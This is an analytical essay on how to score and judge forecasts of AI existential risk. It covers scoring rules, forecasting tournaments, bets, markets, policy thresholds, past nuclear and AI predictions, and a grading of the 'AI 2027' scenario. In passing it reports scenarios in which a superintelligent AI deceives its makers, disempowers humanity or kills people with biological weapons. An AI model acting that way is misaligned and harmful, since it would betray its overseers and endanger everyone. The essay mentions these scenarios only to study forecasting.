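The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

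ln(p) if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not

A perfect score is again 0, but there is no limit to how bad a score can be. The chiefs gave failure a 70% chance, so they would score ln(0.7), or −0.36.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when something happens that forecasters considered almost impossible. A forecaster who had given it a 1% chance would get a Brier score of 0.98, and one who had given it one in a million would get 0.999998, which is barely worse. Their logarithmic scores would be −4.6 and −13.8. A forecaster who had said 0% would get a logarithmic score of minus infinity, and no number of later successes could raise their average. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend logarithmic scores for existential risks because they are more sensitive to differences between small probabilities.

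### Why honest forecasts get the best expected score

Both scores are proper scoring rules, so forecasters expect to do best by stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p. The expected Brier score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster's answer affects only (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q. Someone who believes 10% expects a score of 0.09 for saying so and 0.10 for saying 0% or 20%.

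The expected logarithmic score is:

q ln(p) + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

As p rises, the expected score changes at the rate q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p). This rate is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above q, so the expected score is highest when p equals q.

A simpler rule that penalized forecasters by the absolute difference between p and o would not be proper. A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% would expect a penalty of 0.18 for reporting 10%, but only 0.10 for reporting 0%. Forecasters would therefore minimize their expected penalty by reporting 0% for every catastrophe they considered unlikely.

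Some scholars want to penalise underestimates of existential risk more heavily than overestimates, because an underestimate could lead to far more deaths. Karger and colleagues opposed this in a 2022 paper, because officials would have reason to discount forecasts if forecasters were rewarded for exaggerating. Governments can instead take the forecast as it is and give extra weight to catastrophe when they decide what to do.

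### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

An average Brier score has three parts:

calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions, giving a 10% chance on 60 of them and a 70% chance on the other 40. Forty of the 100 events happen.

| Stated probability | Questions | Events that happened | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 12 (20%) | 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.006 | 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.024 |
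| 70% | 40 | 28 (70%) | 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.7)² = 0 | 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.036 |
| All | 100 | 40 (40%) | 0.006 | 0.060 |

Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities were from the actual frequencies. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. It is the overall frequency multiplied by its complement, here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The average score is therefore:

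0.006 − 0.060 + 0.240 = 0.186

Someone who said 40% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but had no resolution, and would have scored worse, at 0.24. Good calibration alone doesn't show that a person can tell a dangerous situation from a safe one.

It is easy to get a good score on rare events. If only 1% of events happen, a forecaster who says 1% every time gets a Brier score of about 0.01, where 0 is perfect, without knowing anything about the individual cases. Comparing the scores of people who answered different questions is therefore misleading.

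### What a safe century would show

Suppose one forecaster gives human extinction from AI by 2100 a 10% chance, and another gives it 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament.

| | Forecaster who said 10% | Forecaster who said 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if humanity survives | 0.01 | 0.000016 |
| Logarithmic score if humanity survives | −0.105 | −0.004 |
| Brier score if humanity dies out | 0.81 | 0.992 |
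| Logarithmic score if humanity dies out | −2.3 | −5.5 |

If humanity survives, that is very weak evidence in the optimist's favour, even though the pessimist's Brier score is 625 times the optimist's. The optimist gave survival a 99.6% chance and the pessimist gave it 90%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.996/0.9, or about 1.1. A reader who had considered the two equally credible in advance should afterwards favour the optimist by only 52.5% to 47.5%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 30 safe centuries, each with a separate pair of forecasts like these.

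Extinction would favour the pessimist's forecast by 25 to 1, but nobody would be left to score it. This also undermines the proof that honest forecasts get the best expected score. If a score counts only when humanity survives, a forecaster who believes the probability of extinction is q but states p has an expected Brier score of (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p is zero. Forecasters who cared only about their reputation should then say 0% whatever they believed. A global catastrophe that left most people alive would not create this problem, because the survivors could still score the forecasts.

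Even when forecasts of rare events can be scored, it takes hundreds of questions to tell similar forecasts apart. Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions about unrelated events. One always says 1%, the other always says 3%, and one of them is right. A judge counts how many of the events happened and picks the forecaster whose figure makes that count more likely. After 100 questions, the judge would pick the wrong forecaster 26% of the time if the true figure is 1%, and 19% of the time if it is 3%. After 500 questions, those error rates would fall to 3% and 7%.

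Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, compare two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never states less than 1%. They calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around 100 million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better logarithmic score, and around a trillion for the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect this kind of exaggeration from a track record.

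Those figures assume that the two people answer different questions, so most of the difference between their scores comes from luck. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and about 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. If all the questions are about such events, about 1,000 are enough. Researchers could therefore find out whether someone exaggerates small risks in general by using a very unusual set of questions, but they still wouldn't know whether that person exaggerates the risk from AI.

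### Scoring forecasters against one another

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes that forecasters compete to predict what other skilled forecasters will say. Organisers divide people with good forecasting records into two teams and pay each person according to how closely they predict the other team's median forecast. Organisers can then score forecasts about 2100 within days. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this method in its 2022 tournament.

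Rewarding people for matching each other's answers doesn't obviously encourage them to look for the truth. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Once the others have settled on an answer, nobody gains by giving a different one. Karger and colleagues propose including at least one person who everyone knows will work hard. The others must then work hard to match that person, provided that careful work leads everyone to the same answer.

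The researchers tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people, who answered ten questions about the end of that month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, and another for matching a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win a prize only by chance. The median error score, where lower is better, was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the control group. When the researchers also scored how well people judged the range of possible outcomes, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group but better than the control group.

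This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder. But the outcomes were less than four weeks away, and participants could look up recent data on most of the subjects. Careful work on AI extinction has not led people to agree. The mathematical model behind the method also assumes that each forecaster's information is right on average. If they all make the same mistake, the method rewards them for it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the published medians from 2022 give future participants an obvious number to copy.

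Someone with private information may also do better by ignoring it if the other team is unlikely to find it. Karger and colleagues calculate that if each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. That gives forecasters a reason to use something like an untranslated article that anyone might find, but not secret test results at an AI company, which outsiders have almost no chance of finding and which could be the most important evidence.

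### Bets that pay before the end of the world

A pessimist who makes an ordinary bet on extinction can never collect. *Betting on bad futures* describes a solution that the economist Garett Jones suggested in 2012, in which the optimist pays first and the pessimist repays a larger sum if the world survives.

The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2017. Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, so a disaster that killed 99% of people would not count as the end of the world. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan reports making a second bet on the same terms, except that he paid $250 for a promise of $500.

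The price is mostly an interest rate rather than a forecast. Doubling money in 13 years takes a return of 5.5% a year after inflation, and Caplan called the deal primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below that. In a comment on his post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world either.

Suppose that, if there were no danger, someone would value $100 now as much as $129 in 2030, a return of about 2% a year. On financial grounds alone, they should accept Caplan's terms only if they think the chance of doom is above 35%, because a 65% chance of having to repay $200 costs about $129. But if a bank would lend to them at 2%, they should borrow from the bank instead, however likely they think doom is. So we can infer what someone believes from their accepting the bet only if we know what other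 loans they could get.

Yudkowsky's explanation makes his bet even harder to interpret. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning his, so he jokingly proposed using Caplan's luck to save the world. He added that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong belief. Yudkowsky might also be unable to pay if he lost, and either man would lose very little on a $100 bet.

In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a bet that is easier to settle, on whether the world economy will change dramatically by the end of 2044. Karnofsky suspects it will but is undecided about whether the change will be good or bad. The bet can show who was right about the size of AI's effects, but not about the danger.

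### Why market prices can miss extinction

Prediction markets combine many bets into one price, but here too, no one could collect winnings from a correct bet on extinction. Even a trader who gives extinction a 50% chance should bet against it, because that bet wins in every future in which anyone can spend the money. The price could therefore stay close to zero even if every trader thought the risk was high.

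Market organisers can cancel the bets if everyone dies. Manifold's *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, a market on whether Yudkowsky will admit he was wrong, has such a rule. Traders can then ignore futures without survivors, so the price is a forecast conditional on somebody surviving and does not measure how likely survival is.

Long deadlines also distort market prices. At a real interest rate of 2%, a guaranteed payment of $1 in 2100 is worth about 23 cents today, so few people would pay much more than that for a contract that pays $1 in 2100 if humanity survives, however confident they were. In a 2022 paper, Karger and colleagues prefer to collect forecasts directly and combine them, partly because earlier research found this more accurate than markets on questions that take months or years to resolve.

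### Checking the reasoning instead of the outcome

Readers can check a set of forecasts for contradictions, such as a lower probability of the same event by a later deadline, without waiting for the outcome. Even consistent forecasts can have surprising implications. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance by 2036 and an 11% chance by 2100 must think that, if humanity survives until 2036, the risk over the next 64 years is only about 1%. That may be reasonable, but the forecaster should be able to explain why, for example by arguing that within a decade people will either solve the alignment problem or die out.

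Written reasons help readers find out how much evidence lies behind a number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) imagines that you have seen three of a die's six faces, one with a star and two blank. From those faces, you might estimate a one-in-three chance of rolling a star. But only one of the six faces definitely has a star, while as many as four could have one. Lohn calls the share that the evidence supports (one in six) Belief, and the share that it doesn't rule out (four in six) Plausibility.

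Lohn proposes asking experts how likely a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence is for and against it. Someone who says 25% might assign 0.25 of their confidence to catastrophe, 0.75 against it and none to ignorance. Someone else might assign 0.001 to catastrophe, 0.003 against it and 0.996 to ignorance. Both give a probability of 25%, because Lohn divides the evidence for catastrophe by the total evidence for and against it. But a single good study would probably change the second person's answer far more than the first person's.

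These extra questions would make disagreements easier to understand, but the answers are no easier to score, as Lohn acknowledges. The answers are also easy to misuse. Suppose two independent experts assign 0.15 and 0.20 to catastrophe. If they attribute everything else to ignorance, their combined Belief is 0.32. If they count everything else as evidence against catastrophe, a common method of combining them gives about 0.04. Anyone combining the figures therefore needs to find out first which the experts meant.

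Reviewers who judge a forecast by its written reasons can find missing evidence and faulty steps. But a good writer can argue well for a bad forecast, so reviewers can't tell from the quality of an argument whether its author can predict the future.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable for public policy, although they don't object to their use in research or private decisions. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with similar past cases, a reliable theory or a record of good judgement, and that none of these is available for this risk.

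Forecasters of AI extinction lack the kind of data and theory that insurers and astronomers use. Insurers have millions of past accidents to learn from, and astronomers have watched thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often large ones occur. titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that a trend in deaths from today's AI would probably imply a very low risk, but would be of little use for predicting the risk from the future systems that people fear. A record of predicting elections also doesn't show that someone can predict the effects of superintelligence.

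Their objection is also political. They argue that a government must give people reasons for limiting their freedom, and that a forecast of 10% is not such a reason. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would harm the people and companies that benefit from open models. They also suspect that estimates are too high, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting.

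One of their arguments for this suspicion is weaker than it looks. They say the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates so severely that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should choose the higher end. But the best answer is the mean, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Even when a few high values pull the mean up, it is still the right figure for a bet, so stating it isn't an exaggeration.

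In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger argues for publishing numerical forecasts. He says officials already rely on forecasts when they make decisions but usually leave them unstated. In hearings about AI, participants assume that the risk is large enough to matter without saying how large. A published estimate gives people something definite to disagree with. But Karger concedes that nobody knows how to collect estimates of very small probabilities reliably, and that officials find it hard to act on a number from strangers who give no reasons.

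He is right that refusing to state a probability doesn't avoid making a judgement. Suppose a policy costs C, would cut the risk of a catastrophe by a fraction f, and the catastrophe would cost L. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, the policy is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is greater than:

C / (f × L)

As an invented example, suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, and a policy would cut the risk by a tenth. If the policy costs $10 billion, it is worthwhile at any probability above 0.1%, so the forecasters who said 10% and 0.4% should both support it. If it costs $500 billion, the threshold is 5%, and only the forecaster who said 10% should support it. A government that rejects the policy at $10 billion is acting as if the risk were below 0.1%, unless it doubts the other figures or objects to the policy for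 another reason.

Those other figures can be as uncertain as the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk, which would make f negative and the policy harmful whatever the forecast. A commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable principle for laws, but it doesn't show that doing nothing is safe. People who never agreed to the development of superintelligence would also bear the consequences if it went wrong.

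Sarma and colleagues suggest using forecasts to choose which futures to prepare for. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Governments could similarly decide in advance which events should make them reconsider their plans, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. This avoids arguments about whether the risk is 2% or 4%. But officials still need a rough judgement of probability to decide which futures are plausible enough to prepare for.

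The two sides agree on more than the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay suggests. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor already wanted policies that would help across a range of risks, even if the true risk were negligible. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they also expect slow-moving institutions to limit how fast it changes society. They favour many kinds of defence, with more attention to society's ability to withstand harm, and plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents had written. These tests could provide early warning without an estimate of the probability of doom.

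Their argument is convincing against any expensive policy that depends on one headline figure, but much less so against a policy that would be worthwhile at both 0.4% and 10%, because the exact number then makes no difference. The hardest decisions are about very costly measures that could be essential if the pessimists are right, such as a long halt to AI development. Expert estimates vary too widely to settle these decisions, and leaving the numbers out would not make them any easier.

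### Standards for judging a forecast

A reader can apply these standards without any special knowledge of AI:

- **Event and deadline.** Look for the number of deaths, the date and the test for whether AI was the cause. Without them, nobody can score the forecast.
- **Consistency.** Compare the figure with the same person's forecasts for earlier dates and smaller disasters.
- **Track record.** Ask how many of the forecaster's past questions have resolved, how many were about unlikely events, and how other people did on the same questions.
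- **Rewards.** Find out whether the forecaster stood to gain from being accurate, agreeing with others, persuading people or attracting attention.
- **Reasons.** Look for evidence on both sides and for something that would change the forecaster's mind.
- **Effect on the decision.** Divide the probability by ten, then multiply it by ten (up to 100%). If the best decision stays the same, there is no need to settle the exact figure first.

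## How accurate earlier forecasts have been

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, but the people who made such forecasts in the 2022 tournament also answered questions with much earlier deadlines. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, on subjects including nuclear weapons, bioweapons, clean energy and AI. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports the results, which are the most direct test so far of the accuracy of people who have also estimated the risk of extinction.

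### Thirty-eight answers from the 2022 tournament

Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The table shows how likely each group had thought this result was, along with the scores that language models reached on three standard tests.

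| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions, although they also thought each outcome less likely than not. The Olympiad result alone favours their forecast by 3.7 to 1. If the questions were independent, the combined evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four results depend on the same general progress in language models, so the true ratio is probably between these two figures.

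Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in an earlier contest. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict the best AI score on the MATH benchmark in June 2022. They expected about 13%, and the actual score was 50%.

The tournament's participants overestimated progress in clean energy, so they did not simply underestimate new technology in general. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Participants also expected machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air to capture 32 to 60 times as much as the machines actually did.

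Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. Educated members of the public did far worse, at about the level of the bottom 3% of participants. Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. It may have slightly beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

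The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts no change would be right about global catastrophes until the first one happened, so its success on these questions is no reason to use it to forecast catastrophes.

The institute had hoped to learn from these questions whose forecasts about 2100 deserve more trust. But the correlation between short-range accuracy and beliefs about each long-range risk was close to zero, so the results support neither optimists nor pessimists. The test was weak, because few of the questions were about AI and, with at most 169 participants, it usually could not distinguish a true correlation of 0.1 from zero.

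### Why faster AI progress does not settle the risk

A superforecaster who gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold underestimated how fast AI would improve. That person may also have underestimated the risk of catastrophe, depending on why they thought the risk was low.

Suppose someone shares the median estimates of the 2026 expert panel, a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For simplicity, suppose these are the only possibilities. If the events of 2025 raise this person's probability of rapid progress from 10% to 50%, the overall risk roughly doubles:

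0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%

Others doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe for reasons that have little to do with how fast it advances. The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's argument in 2023 gave an 80% chance that highly capable planning systems would be possible by 2070, and a 90% chance of strong incentives to build them. Their overall estimate of the risk was low mainly because they doubted that such systems would do great damage and then disempower humanity. Raising both figures to 100% increases the product of their estimates only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

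Faster progress can also change when a catastrophe might happen more than how likely it is overall. Someone who used to expect superhuman AI in 2060 and now expects it in 2030 should give a much higher probability of catastrophe by 2050, but not necessarily by 2100. The main reason to raise the probability for 2100 too is that people would have less time to make the technology safe.

A forecaster who was almost 98% sure about AI and turned out to be wrong should also be less sure of other judgements about AI. Greater uncertainty will usually raise an optimist's risk estimate when it is as low as 0.4%, because there is far more room for error above that figure than below it.

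### Forecasts made 10 and 25 years ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts are overconfident. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he says that when they were 90% sure an event would happen, it happened about 70% of the time.

Most of those forecasts looked no more than five years ahead. But in 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and well-educated generalists 25-year questions, the last of which came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024). Participants had estimated how likely each of about 20 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power and test a weapon. Three did so: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. The 1997 group also estimated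 the likelihood of 40 border changes and secessions, nine of which happened.

Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did. Over 10 and 25 years, they also beat a rule based on the actual rate of change, which forecasters could not have known in advance. When specialists thought a country was more likely than not to get nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. Specialists were no better than generalists at predicting changes to borders, and forecasters' errors on that topic grew about 2.5 times as fast with longer deadlines as their errors on nuclear weapons.

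This is the best evidence that people can sometimes forecast 25 years ahead, but it comes from only 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. Advanced AI changes quickly and has no close precedent, so it is much harder to forecast.

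In 1997 they also asked when someone would next use a nuclear weapon in combat. These are the average answers.

| Nuclear weapon used within | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used a nuclear weapon by 2022, so the specialists scored better. But they had given 25 years without nuclear use an 89% chance and the others had given it 82%, so the outcome favours the specialists by only 1.09 to 1. Participants who considered nuclear deterrence robust also scored better than those who considered it fragile, but this was bound to happen in a peaceful period because the first group had given war a lower probability. If a war had broken out, the specialists would have scored worse than the others.

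The specialists' forecasts were at least more consistent. If the risk stays constant, 11% over 25 years becomes 37% over a century, close to the 40% they gave. The others' 18% becomes 55%, well above the 42% they gave. People often underestimate how quickly a small risk adds up. Even so, both groups gave nearly the same answers for 2047 and 2097, so knowing which group has done better so far doesn't help to choose between them.

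### Why most old forecasts teach so little

Luke Muehlhauser examined past forecasting exercises in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, but learned little from them about the accuracy of such forecasts. Many forecasts were too vague to check. In 1964, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use at some time between 1972 and 1988, but did not say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be.

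Even a clear forecast may be impossible to score fairly if nobody recorded how confident the forecaster was, and older forecasting exercises rarely recorded this. One forecast from 1972 was that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. That error is more serious if the forecaster was certain than if they were unsure.

The same problem affects some modern forecasts. The State of AI Report, an annual review by an investor, publishes about ten predictions for the following year and later grades them itself. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. A forecaster who gave each a 50% chance would have been about right, while one who gave each a 90% chance would have been far too confident.

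Muehlhauser also found that old forecasting exercises seldom included a simple rule for comparison, and that their organisers often had no plan to check the results. He concludes that we have very little evidence of how good long-range forecasts are, not that they are useless. This lack of evidence should worry anyone who relies on a forecast for 2100.

### Nuclear wars that did not happen

In December 1960 the British novelist and former physicist C. P. Snow told American scientists in his speech *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science* that without an agreement on nuclear tests, the arms race would speed up and spread to other countries, and some of the bombs would go off within ten years. He called this a certainty. Over the next ten years, no nuclear weapon exploded in war or by accident.

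The most dangerous part of Snow's scenario came true without the result that he thought was certain. The world's stock of warheads grew by more than half during the 1960s. His defenders can point out that his forecast was conditional and that the future he warned about only partly arrived, because in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left underground tests legal.

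Later forecasters were less certain. In his book *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004), the political scientist Graham Allison judged that, on the current path, a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States within a decade was more likely than not. The median specialist surveyed in 2005 gave a nuclear attack within ten years a 20% chance. Neither attack happened, but the specialists had put the chance of no attack at 80%, so the outcome hardly counts against them.

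A long series of decades without a nuclear attack is stronger evidence than a single one. If the chance of an attack had been 50% in every decade since 1945, the chance of eight decades without one would be 0.4%. If it had been 20% per decade, the chance would be 17%. The record is therefore very hard to reconcile with repeated claims that nuclear war is more likely than not within ten years, but it would be only mildly surprising if the chance were 20% per decade.

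A warning can also lead people to prevent the disaster it predicts. If a forecast frightens governments into signing a treaty and the disaster never comes, the forecaster may have been right about what would have happened without the treaty. But nobody can observe that, and a forecaster could use the same excuse for every failure. The fairest solution is for forecasters to write down in advance which actions would cancel the forecast. If nobody takes those actions and the disaster still doesn't happen, the forecast counts as wrong.

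### Seventy years of dates for human-level AI

Around 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists, according to Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Among those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial. Their answers included no numbers or dates, so they can't be scored for accuracy.

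Predictions of when human-level AI will arrive are easier to check. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 of them, going back to the 1950s. About a third put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years after the prediction, which is soon enough to sound important but too far away for the forecaster to be embarrassed by a mistake. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed much the same pattern. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which does not fit the popular theory that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying.

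Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016) reported the mistake in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and both researchers accepted the correction. The column they had read as "expert" recorded how someone had arrived at a prediction. Several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts.

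Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. Among people working specifically on human-level AI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. The corrected data are too sparse to show which group was more accurate.

The preference for dates about 20 years away is a good reason to distrust such dates, but it doesn't make any particular one wrong. A forecaster who said "in 20 years" in 2010 was predicting 2030, and may yet be right. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* similarly rates AI predictions as less reliable than many other kinds but still fairly informative, and as somewhat biased towards early dates because optimists are more likely to become experts and to publish.

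Recent forecasts have more often predicted AI progress too late than too early. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

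Todd's account is more credible because he also includes his own mistakes. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Forecasts of what AI can do have therefore been less accurate than forecasts of how quickly it changes the wider world, and a catastrophe depends on both.

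### How "AI 2027" has fared

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) has more milestones to check than most forecasts of catastrophe. It describes AI taking over programming and then AI research during 2027, and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI wipes out humanity with biological weapons in mid-2030. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year for the breakthrough, but each thought it at least as likely to come later.

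Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write AI 2027, checked its early milestones in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The table shows some of their results and a later revenue figure from Todd.

| Milestone | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
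| Leading company's annual revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annual revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Leader's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Lifland and Kokotajlo found in February 2026 that overall progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they raised this to roughly 75%. The figure depends on how they combine the results. In February, a simple average of the 15 numerical predictions gave 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, so they averaged by category instead.

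Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would only delay its events. The breakthrough year, 2027, begins 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after. At that pace, the events of 2027 would begin after 28 months and end after 44, running from about August 2027 to December 2028.

The authors have moved their expected dates both later and earlier. In January 2026, after they had postponed them, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reported in a headline that AI would no longer destroy the world soon. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that can replace human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

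In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now think AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Their main reason is an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI itself accounts for around 80% of the speed-up, which would put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. But METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the lower end there would be much less acceleration to explain.

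Forecasters should revise their dates when they get new evidence, but these revisions show that a reader shouldn't plan around any one date.

Critics disagree about how accurate the scenario is. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff had expected slower progress, found after a year that many of the scenario's predictions were uncomfortably close to reality.

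The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that tests with clear right answers exaggerate what AI can do in messy real work. The length of task that OpenAI's AI could reliably complete grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario predicts, according to data from inside the company. The objection is serious because the scenario depends on AI doing real research. But it doesn't directly contradict METR's estimate of the overall speed of progress at Anthropic, a company for which Naam had little comparable data.

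This grading covers only abilities, money and speed. It doesn't test whether a superintelligent AI would deceive its makers and kill people, which is the part that makes *AI 2027* a forecast of catastrophe. *AI 2027* also has a second, much more hopeful ending that starts from roughly the same premises. Even if every milestone before the two endings split came true on time, readers still wouldn't know which ending to expect.

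### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now compete with the best human forecasters. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and AI systems and which no AI had won before, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). When Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). In spring 2025 they had led by about 20 points.

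These are impressive results on questions that resolve within months. Most of the questions that first identified superforecasters also looked only one to six months ahead. Over such periods most things stay the same, and a forecaster who follows the news closely has an advantage. Over decades, unforeseen wars, inventions and changes of government can matter more than anything in today's news.

Short-term forecasts also allow more practice than long-term ones. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts tend to judge well when they repeat similar tasks and quickly learn whether they were right. Developers can test an AI system on thousands of short-term questions and correct its mistakes, but they can't do this with questions about 2100 because the answers aren't known yet.

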